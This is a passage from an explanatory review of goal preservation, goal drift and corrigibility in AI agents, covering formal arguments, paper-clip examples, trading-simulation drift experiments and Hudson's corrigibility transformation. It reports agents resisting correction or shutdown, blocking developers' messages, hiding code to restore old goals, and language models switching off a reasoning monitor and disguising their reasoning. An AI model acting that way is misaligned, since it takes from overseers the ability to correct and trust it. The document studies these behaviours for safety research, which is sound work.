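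The ignorant agent has no incentive either to change its goal or to keep it. It assigns the same value to two plans that take the same actions in the world, even if one of them also installs a policy that would ruin its later performance. It can therefore damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent turns down the chess program's replacement because it foresees that it would stop trying to win, and it still judges the future by wins. The general proof works in a similar way:

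1. Suppose the agent could make a move and also install a new policy that, judged by its original utility function, would sometimes act worse than its present one.
2. Making the same move and keeping the present policy would then have a higher expected value.
3. An agent that maximises realistic value will therefore not install the new policy. Whatever policy it does install will make equally good choices, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

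*Model-based Utility Functions*, an earlier paper by Hibbard (2011), assumes that an agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected value, and proves that such an agent will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and let their agent break ties in any way, but its changes are still harmless when judged by its original goal.

However, some changes to the goal are harmless. The agent could double every score in its utility function without affecting any decision. It could also install a policy that acts badly in situations its own choices will never lead to. The theorem guarantees good performance as judged by the original goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps that goal beyond what such performance requires.

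The designer also doesn't need to penalize self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some self-modifications only make the agent faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that applied to all the others but not to those.

A realistic agent can protect its present goal more than its designers would like. If they want its utility function to improve as it learns about their values, the agent has a reason to stop learning, because it judges the change by its present function. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers the results it expects, and it would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal.

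Only the realistic agent of the three considers everything in the paper clip table. The ignorant agent expects to continue as before whichever rewrite it chooses, so all four options look the same to it. The hedonistic agent's choice depends on what it would want after losing its goal. If the new goal were easy to satisfy, the full rewrite C would appeal to it because C is the most likely to give it that goal.

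The theorem still doesn't determine which rewrite a realistic paper clip agent should choose. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's initial policy is already the best possible, so no change can improve it. The paper clip agent can improve, and it has to decide how much risk to its goal to accept for the extra output.

### One expected output in place of two scores

Suppose the agent makes no clips once it has lost its goal. Its expected daily output is then its output while it has the goal, multiplied by the chance that the goal survives. In the notation of the table, where retention is in tenths, this is

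$$P(x) \times \frac{R(x)}{10}.$$

| Option | Output while the goal survives | Chance that the goal survives | Expected daily output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no change | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| B, limited rewrite | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| C, full rewrite | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| D, clumsy rewrite | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Fair coin toss between A and C | 1 or 10 | 100% or 10% | 1 |

B comes first. Heads and tails both have an expected output of 1, so the coin toss does too.

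An agent choosing between its present state and a rewrite should accept the rewrite if

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}} > \frac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}}.$$

The agent accepts a move only if output rises by a larger factor than the survival chance falls. By this test, it accepts a move from A to B but refuses one from B to C.

This is the product rule. A designer who multiplies the scores to balance two aims has to explain why doubling one should make up for halving the other. For an agent that only wants clips, however, the rule follows from the definition of an average, because the agent has a single objective and retention matters to it only as a probability. Output is therefore worth nothing to it without the goal, so it fails Fishburn's test for adding the two scores.

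The result depends on what happens after the goal is lost. An agent might go on making some clips for another reason, such as pleasing customers. If it made them at a fraction $f$ of its usual rate, and those clips counted too, the expected outputs would be

- $1$ for A
- $2.5 + 2.5f$ for B
- $1 + 9f$ for C.

C overtakes B once $f$ is above about 0.23. If $f$ were 1, losing the goal would not affect output, so the agent would have no instrumental reason to keep it. If the agent came to hate paper clips and destroyed them, $f$ would be negative and the case for A would be stronger.

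This reasoning also does not ensure that the goal survives for long. Suppose the agent could repeat the limited rewrite, multiplying its output by five and halving the goal's chance of survival each time. Every rewrite would raise expected output by a factor of 2.5, so the agent would always accept another. After ten, its expected output would be about 9,500 units a day, but the chance that it still had its goal would be about 0.1%. Real output could not grow like this for long, but the example shows that an agent can value keeping its goal only as a means, forecast accurately and still be almost certain to lose it.

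### Whether a separate preservation goal can help

The reader who objected to Goertzel's 2008 proposal had this kind of agent in mind. If the agent already keeps its goal whenever that helps, adding preservation as a separate goal can only make it keep the original goal when that doesn't help. The reader first wrote that this addition would necessarily lower the expected achievement of the original goal, then corrected the claim to say that the addition could not raise it. The reader still expected a small loss in practice, because the agent would spend more resources on defending its goals.

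The corrected claim is easy to prove for an agent that forecasts accurately. Let $J(x)$ be the expected output of option $x$, and let $x^*$ be the option with the highest $J$. If the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its goal, it maximises $J(x) + \lambda K(x)$, where $K(x)$ is the chance that the goal survives and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The option it chooses can't have an expected output above $J(x^*)$, because no option does.

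In the paper clip example, the sums are $1 + \lambda$ for A, $2.5 + 0.5\lambda$ for B and $1 + 0.1\lambda$ for C. With a small bonus, the agent still prefers B, but once $\lambda$ is above 3, it prefers A and its expected output falls from 2.5 to 1.

The proof fails if the agent's forecasts are wrong. Goertzel's proposal allowed for this possibility: abandoning a goal might look better than it really is. Suppose the agent underestimates how likely the rewrites are to destroy its goal:

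| Option | True survival chance | Chance the agent expects | True expected output | Output the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 2.5 | 4 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 1 | 6 |

Without a bonus, the agent chooses C and gets a true expected output of 1. With a bonus, it compares $1 + \lambda$ for A, $4 + 0.8\lambda$ for B and $6 + 0.6\lambda$ for C. For any $\lambda$ between 10 and 15, B scores highest, and the true expected output rises to 2.5. The separate preservation goal therefore makes the original goal more likely to succeed, because it compensates for a forecasting error.

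The reader replied that if designers can foresee that the agent will be misled, the agent should be able to foresee it too and be more careful in such situations. It could even give itself a preservation goal if that turned out to be the best solution. This is a good answer for an agent that knows its own weaknesses, but an agent that consistently underestimates drift may not notice that it does, though designers who have tested earlier versions might.

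Even then, they would do better to correct the forecasts if they can. An agent that correctly estimates the goal's chances of survival chooses B without a bonus. A bonus below 10 doesn't help, and one above 15 leads the agent to choose A. A bonus is also harmful if the agent errs in the opposite direction. An agent that gave B only a 15% chance of preserving the goal and C only 5% would expect them to produce 0.75 and 0.5, and would stay at A. A bonus for keeping the goal would strengthen its preference for A.

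We have reason to expect an agent choosing from a long list of rewrites to err in favour of drastic ones. Even if its estimates of drift are right on average, the rewrite that looks best is more likely than the others to be one whose danger it has underestimated. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows the effects of its self-modifications, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

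### The timing problem

All of this assumes that a rational agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its current goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom need the argument for goal preservation to work with means-rationality alone, because they want it to apply to agents with almost any goal, however pointless.

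Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that giving it up is irrational. Suppose someone has the goal of eating cake whenever it is offered. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she missed no opportunity to eat it while she had the goal. By the time she refused cake on Tuesday, she no longer had the goal. On this view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

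One critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. Marian knows this but decides not to press the button. The critic argues that this decision is itself irrational, because she still wants the wall to be blue when she rejects something she needs to do to make it blue.

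Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure that she will lack something she needs tomorrow, for example by selling her only paintbrush. But they make an exception when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. If she sells the brush, she will wake up with a goal she can't achieve, whereas if she lets the goal lapse, the wall will stay unpainted but painting it will no longer be her goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

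The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, not if it fails to achieve it. This seems right. If Marian does everything she should and a storm washes off the paint, she has failed but isn't irrational. If she doesn't press the button and a neighbour happens to paint the wall blue, that luck doesn't make her decision any better.

The disagreement depends on what Marian's goal is about. If she wants the wall to be blue, letting the goal lapse and selling the brush are equally bad, because both leave the wall unpainted. If what matters is that she never fails at a goal she still has, only selling the brush counts against her. She could either press the button and finish the job or let the goal lapse, since neither would lead to a failure.

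This second way of judging differs slightly from that of the hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues, which prefers a goal that is easy to satisfy and will change its goal to get one. Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning a goal is permissible, not that agents will do it. Their argument also applies to agents that can plan ahead, since Marian knows exactly what will happen if she doesn't press the button.

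The calculation of expected output holds for the paper clip agent if the agent's choices depend on how many clips it expects. Such an agent chooses B over C, whether or not choosing C would be irrational. Southan and colleagues show that an agent that has a goal in some looser sense might not choose this way. It could intend to make clips whenever it has the goal, without caring whether it will have the goal tomorrow. Whether AI systems would turn out like that depends on how people build and train them, so we can't settle it by appealing to means-rationality.

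### Agents with randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how often rationality would favour keeping one's desires, rather than what it requires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. A desire function gives each possible course of events a number, and Gallow assumes three things about these numbers: every course of events gets the same number on average, numbers above and below the average are equally likely, and the number for one course of events is independent of the number for another.

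In a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The odds change if Sia first decides whether to keep her desires and then chooses between two prizes, $a$ and $b$. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever prize she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will make her pick $a$. She therefore compares the better of two outcomes with a single fixed outcome:

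$$\max\{D(\text{keep}, a),\; D(\text{keep}, b)\} \quad\text{against}\quad D(\text{change}, a).$$

Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is two thirds. With nine prizes to choose from later, the chance would be nine tenths.

Sia's desires here can include desires about her own desires. She may prefer getting $a$ after her desires change to getting it without a change, or the reverse. Some random desires therefore lead her to favour change for its own sake, and others lead her to favour keeping her desires as they are. The overall tendency to keep them comes from the value of being able to choose later.

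Cases where keeping a goal prevents an agent from achieving it are also easy to describe. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right-hand button as often as possible, and pressing that one changes her goal back. In ten presses, she will press the left-hand button five times. To keep her original goal throughout, she could never press the left-hand button, which is all she wants to do.

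Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. He would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, the paper clip agent would prefer to have B's output with A's certainty of keeping its goal, but since it can't have both, it accepts a 50% risk of losing the goal.

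Gallow's analysis gives more support to keeping one's desires than to most other items on Bostrom's list. He finds no general tendency towards self-preservation, better technology or acquiring resources. One critic objected that his models were unlikely to show such tendencies because they leave out actions that would put Sia in a better position to pursue her goals later. The result about desires is less open to this objection because it concerns a two-stage choice.

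This result still covers only one simple decision. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many others, but he doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions a real agent would face, so his result gives no overall figure for how often agents would keep their desires. Random sampling is also a strong assumption, which he adopts for the sake of Bostrom's argument. He notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else.

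### When changing the goal pays

Miller and colleagues look at cases in which an agent can achieve more of its goal by at least partly giving it up. In their opening story, programmers discover that their paper clip maximiser is nearly as intelligent as they are and consider switching it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, since the maximiser would have no reason to keep its word once it was safe. So the maximiser rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to clips and to the programmers' wishes.

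Suppose an AI would make 10 units a day with its original goal but has a 90% chance of being switched off. Its expected output is 1 unit a day. If a new goal halves its production but ensures that the programmers leave it running, it will make 5. Changing the goal therefore serves the original goal better than keeping it.

It might seem that the agent could do even better by acting as if it had the new goal while secretly keeping the old one. Miller and colleagues reply that this doesn't work if the programmers respond to the goal itself and can see enough of it to tell the difference. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

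1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

These cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's self-modifications affect what it observes only through the actions they lead to. This assumption excludes programmers who read the agent's code and treat the agent differently as a result.

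Bargaining is another example. Two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents do this, neither gets anything. An agent might also adopt a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to threaten it. But blackmail is hard to define, since a café that refuses to hand over a coffee without payment is also making a demand.

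Becoming unable to lie has drawbacks as well as benefits. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave it alone, and one who is unsure will raid the surrounding fields. If the agent can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields. If it can't lie, it will tell the attacker when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. The castle is then safe half the time and destroyed the other half. The agent is better off being able to lie if losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid.

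In their oddest case, a paper clip maximiser expects to meet enemies who want to harm it. It publicly changes its utility function to give green paper clips negative value. The enemies then make green paper clips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

How much of its goal an agent would trade away depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than any other to have little reason to change its goal. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. An agent competing for survival among many equals might give up nearly all of its original goal, and the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function.

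An agent that changes its goal to win trust would do better if it could change back afterwards, so it might hide a program in its code to restore the old goal. After the change, though, the agent no longer wants the old goal back, so it has a reason to search for such a program and remove it. Its partners may also fear a reversal, which reduces the trust it gains from changing.

A change that serves the original goal can also lead to later changes that don't. In another story by Miller and colleagues, a paper clip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to clips and half to tacks. They then meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

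Suppose a war would leave them with 100 clips and 100 tacks, while giving in would lead to no clips and 300 tacks. By their shared goal, war is worth 100 and giving in 150, so they give in. The agent that at first wanted only clips has made two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time, and it now works to get rid of clips.

The agent could have protected itself when it joined the alliance by adding a condition against any further change that was worse by its original goal. The new goal would then, in effect, include the clip goal's continued influence, for purely instrumental reasons. But its partner would have to accept the condition, and a thumbtack maximiser would have less reason to trust an ally whose old goal had made it easier to drop thumbtacks later.

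## Goal drift and openness to correction in language-model agents

An agent that weighs up a rewrite has to forecast how it will affect the agent's goal, but language-model agents can lose a goal without doing so. Several experiments have measured this kind of drift. They test something narrower than goal retention but are useful evidence on whether real agents keep the goals people give them.

### A fund manager under pressure

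In the share-trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, the agent managed a fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it held. The fast-growing companies had high emissions and the clean ones grew slowly, so the agent couldn't serve both goals.

In some runs, which lasted 30 simulated quarters, the agent received messages that favoured the other goal. For example, pension funds complained about poor returns, and news articles praised rivals that had dropped their environmental rules. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal.

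Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent put into the right companies with the share in a run without pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each setting. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Stronger instructions, which called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

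They were less effective when the agent had to spend time on a sub-goal. In these runs, it was supposed to pursue profit until the fund held $5 billion, then switch to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission shares. It had to detect on its own when the fund reached the threshold. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and drift generally increased with its length. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investments in 240 runs, although in the hardest setting it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models were also more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

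### Copying the record

A language model chooses each action by continuing a record that includes its instructions, the messages it has received and its earlier actions. As the record grows, the instructions end up further back, which might weaken their influence. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance alone could not explain the original drift.

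They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The agent drifted more when the record contained more of these replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue any pattern of behaviour in the record, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a similar finding from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, but these breakdowns had no clear connection with how much the model had filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The survey also suggests that drift may occur because many systems compress long records to save space, which can silently erase parts of them.

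### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

If agents copy the record, one that keeps its own goal might still drift when it takes over another agent's work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same trading simulation. Their drift score was

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in the right companies} - \text{money in the wrong ones}}{\text{total budget}},$$

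which is 0 if all the money is in the right companies and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike the earlier score, it describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to 0.

With the profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue, for ten quarters, from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. They also tried this with a record that included 32 quarters on a sub-goal.

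In a third test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited its original instructions to give it the emissions goal, and the model continued from its own record.

| Model | After GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | After GPT-4o mini's long sub-goal | After an edit to its own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Returned to zero drift | Adopted the new goal |
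| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Some drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Some drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took over the drift | Some drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Some drift | Adopted the new goal |
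| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Some drift | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Took over the drift | Some drift | Kept the old goal |

After the long sub-goal, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, so small differences in the record seem to matter.

A tendency to obey the original instructions over later ones doesn't explain which models resisted drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the original instructions, both GPT models followed the original instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, although it had readily picked up drift from GPT-4o mini.

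Menon and colleagues repeated the main tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Most models recovered much better from GPT-4o mini's record in this setting than they had when managing a portfolio. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier, but they used only five runs per test and did not investigate the cause. Inherited drift clearly happens, but its size in one simulation doesn't reliably predict its size in another.

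### When an instruction conflicts with training

Some drift takes an agent back towards values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The instruction might be, for example, to send user records without anonymising them. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the opposing value.

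GPT-5 mini always followed the instruction about user records when no comments appealed to privacy, but almost always broke it when they did. When it was told to skip a security check for speed and the comments argued for security, it broke the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It hardly ever drifted from security towards speed or from privacy towards usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy under pressure.

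Saebo and colleagues count disobeying an instruction as drift. But if the agent's original goal includes the values it learned in training, an agent that disobeys an instruction because it refuses to expose private data has kept its goal. A retention score therefore depends on what counts as the original goal.

### Following an instruction and choosing a future goal

These experiments measure how well an agent follows an instruction. None of the agents could choose a rewrite that would improve its results at some risk to its goal, so the experiments don't show how an agent would weigh its performance against its own future goals.

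The trading scores also combine performance and goal retention, since money invested in the right companies is the measure of both. They therefore cannot show a trade-off between the two. An agent that knows its goal but forgets to sell old shares gets the same kind of score as one that has adopted a different goal. Arike and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the agents to state their goals at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs of the hardest setting. This suggests that poor execution does not explain all of the drift, although an agent's account of its own goal is weak evidence.

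GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable models in these tests, date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### The data a frontier would need

No one seems to have published a frontier showing the task performance and goal retention of an agent's possible rewrites. Sahoo and colleagues came closest when they plotted answer quality against drift and described a "Pareto structure" in the results. But their drift index doesn't measure goal retention, and the points came from different tasks and different rounds of revision. A frontier has to compare options that were available in the same situation. On their plot, an answer to an easy question can dominate an answer to a hard one, even if the model couldn't have answered the hard question any better.

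To draw one for real agents, researchers would need:

- several ways of rewriting or retraining the same agent
- the output of each resulting version while it still pursues the original goal
- a separate test of its goal, in situations where the original goal and likely replacements call for different actions
- enough repetitions of each rewrite to estimate how often the goal survives.

Measuring how often the same rewrite destroys the goal requires repeating the rewrite, because testing one rewritten agent many times would show only what happened to that agent.

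The paper clip table shows roughly how many repetitions this would take. The limited rewrite B has an output of 5 and a 50% chance of keeping the goal. On the straight line between A (no change) and C (full rewrite), an output of 5 corresponds to a 60% chance. To show that B lies below that line, researchers would have to detect the ten-point difference. The margin of error around 50% is about 31 points with 10 repetitions, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Even if A and C were known exactly, it would take a few hundred repetitions to be confident that no weighted sum could select B.

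### When the goal should change

Drift is hard for an agent to notice because, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. This supervision helps only if the first agent accepts the correction.

Keeping a goal can conflict with accepting correction. In the paper clip table, a higher chance of keeping the goal counts as better, which makes sense only if the goal is the right one. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons why developers might need to change an agent's goal: they may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned a different goal from the one they specified, or they may have changed their minds. In each case, an agent certain to keep its goal would go on pursuing the wrong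 one.

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets its developers correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B failed a simple test of corrigibility when they kept the old goal after Menon and colleagues edited their instructions. Copying the record can make an agent keep a goal it should give up, as well as lose one it should keep.

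An agent that plans ahead may have a stronger reason to resist correction, because keeping its present goal usually helps it achieve that goal. Forbidding it to refuse corrections doesn't remove this reason, so the agent may instead prevent its developers from sending a correction, or hide the behaviour that would lead to one. If developers reward it for being corrected, it may misbehave on purpose to earn the reward.

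### Hudson's transformation

Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the agent's best actions would be the same even if corrections sent through a designated channel had no effect on its goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by preventing those corrections.

The transformation turns an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one. Let $Q_G(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward, according to $G$, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on pursuing $G$. The steps are as follows:

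1. Give the agent a free way to refuse corrections. Each action then has two versions: $a_0$ refuses any correction that arrives during the action, and $a_1$ accepts it.
2. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its present action.
3. Make that reward equal to $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the long-run value of the refusing version, whichever version the agent chooses.
4. Add a bonus $\delta$ if it chooses the accepting version.
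5. Give the reward as soon as the agent has chosen, before it carries out the action.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } i=1,\\ 0 & \text{if } i=0.\end{cases}$$

The agent optimizes only its present reward, but its actions still account for the future because that reward is a prediction of long-run results.

Suppose the paper clip agent expects to make 10 clips if it works normally and nobody corrects it. There is a 50% chance that its developers will send a correction before it starts, and if it accepts, it will make none. It could also spend some time blocking the developers' messages, or provoking them into sending a correction. Either would cost it one clip's worth of time. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

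| Action | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Block messages, then work | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Provoke a correction, then work | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

With the original goal, the agent works normally and refuses corrections. If the developers take away its ability to refuse, it blocks their messages, because 9 is more than 5. If they instead offer a reward worth 20 clips for each correction it accepts, it provokes one, because 20 is more than the 15 it expects from working normally. With the new goal, it works normally and accepts any correction.

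Under the new goal, the agent gains nothing by blocking messages, because the reward already assumes that it can refuse without penalty. It also gains nothing by provoking a correction, because it gets the same bonus for being willing to accept one whether or not one arrives. Nor can it raise its reward by tampering with its goal, since it has already received the reward by the time the change takes effect. The transformation therefore removes the incentive to keep the goal without adding one to change it.

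This treatment applies only to corrections made through the designated channel. If a rewrite might destroy the goal by accident, that risk still lowers $Q_G$, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. By this reasoning, an agent that makes clips only while it has its goal should still choose B from the original table. It would protect its goal from drift and accidents but not from its developers' corrections, and a single retention score cannot represent that distinction.

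### Conditions on the proof

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, and that the agent performs as well as it would have with the old goal until someone sends a correction. After that, the agent may do badly by the old goal. In the example, it expects to make 5 clips if it accepts corrections and 10 if it refuses them. Corrigibility can therefore make the agent do worse by its original goal, despite Hudson's claim that it doesn't reduce performance.

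The proof applies only to goals that don't value their own preservation. This excludes Goertzel's self-referential goals, because an agent that wants to keep its goal for its own sake has a reason to resist correction, and the transformation doesn't remove that reason. Hudson also assumes that the effects of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has. This excludes developers who respond to the goal itself, as does a similar assumption by Everitt and colleagues, though Hudson expects people to be more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

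An agent that accepts correction might still build one that doesn't. Hudson extends the transformation by adding a penalty for creating such agents, large enough to outweigh any gain from doing so. This works if someone can list the actions that would create them. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, the penalty could apply to training a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but gives no general definition of what counts as creating such an agent.

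### Three experiments

In Hudson's first experiment, agents in a small grid world had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down, unless the agent first pressed a button to disable it. One tile was the designated channel, so the agent was supposed to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. In 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown 89% of the time, close to the highest possible rate. No other type of agent exceeded 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse shutdown disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs, much as the paper clip agent blocks its developers' messages.

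In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received a correction that would make them avoid unripe fruit from then on. When fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted about 98% of corrections, agents with a large reward for being corrected accepted 96%, and standard agents accepted 5%. When fruit was scarce, agents with the transformed goal accepted 95%, and those with the large reward accepted 74%.

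It is less clear whether the large reward made agents seek out corrections. Hudson writes in one place that they often ignored ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, and in another that they did not. In the first experiment, agents with a large reward for shutdown didn't return to the tile to try again, although doing so would have earned them more reward. These experiments therefore don't firmly establish the danger of rewarding correction, although it is clear in theory.

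The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

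However, the original prompt had told the models to avoid getting caught, while the new prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The result shows that the models followed an explicit instruction to leave the monitor on. It doesn't show that training them on the transformed reward would remove a reason to resist correction. Hudson leaves that test for future work.

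The models also cheated successfully in about 92% of cases with the new prompt, much as before. A corrigible agent can still have a bad goal, and it can do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Corrigibility also gives power to whoever controls the correction channel. Hudson warns that they could replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may make changes.

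In a complex environment, nobody can calculate $Q_G$ exactly, so a neural network has to estimate it. Training may also produce a goal that only resembles the transformed goal, and drift could later weaken the agent's willingness to accept corrections. Developers would want the agent to keep that willingness, and Goertzel's recovery test could check whether it returns after damage. But an agent that rebuilds everything it loses might also restore the mistake its developers had just corrected.
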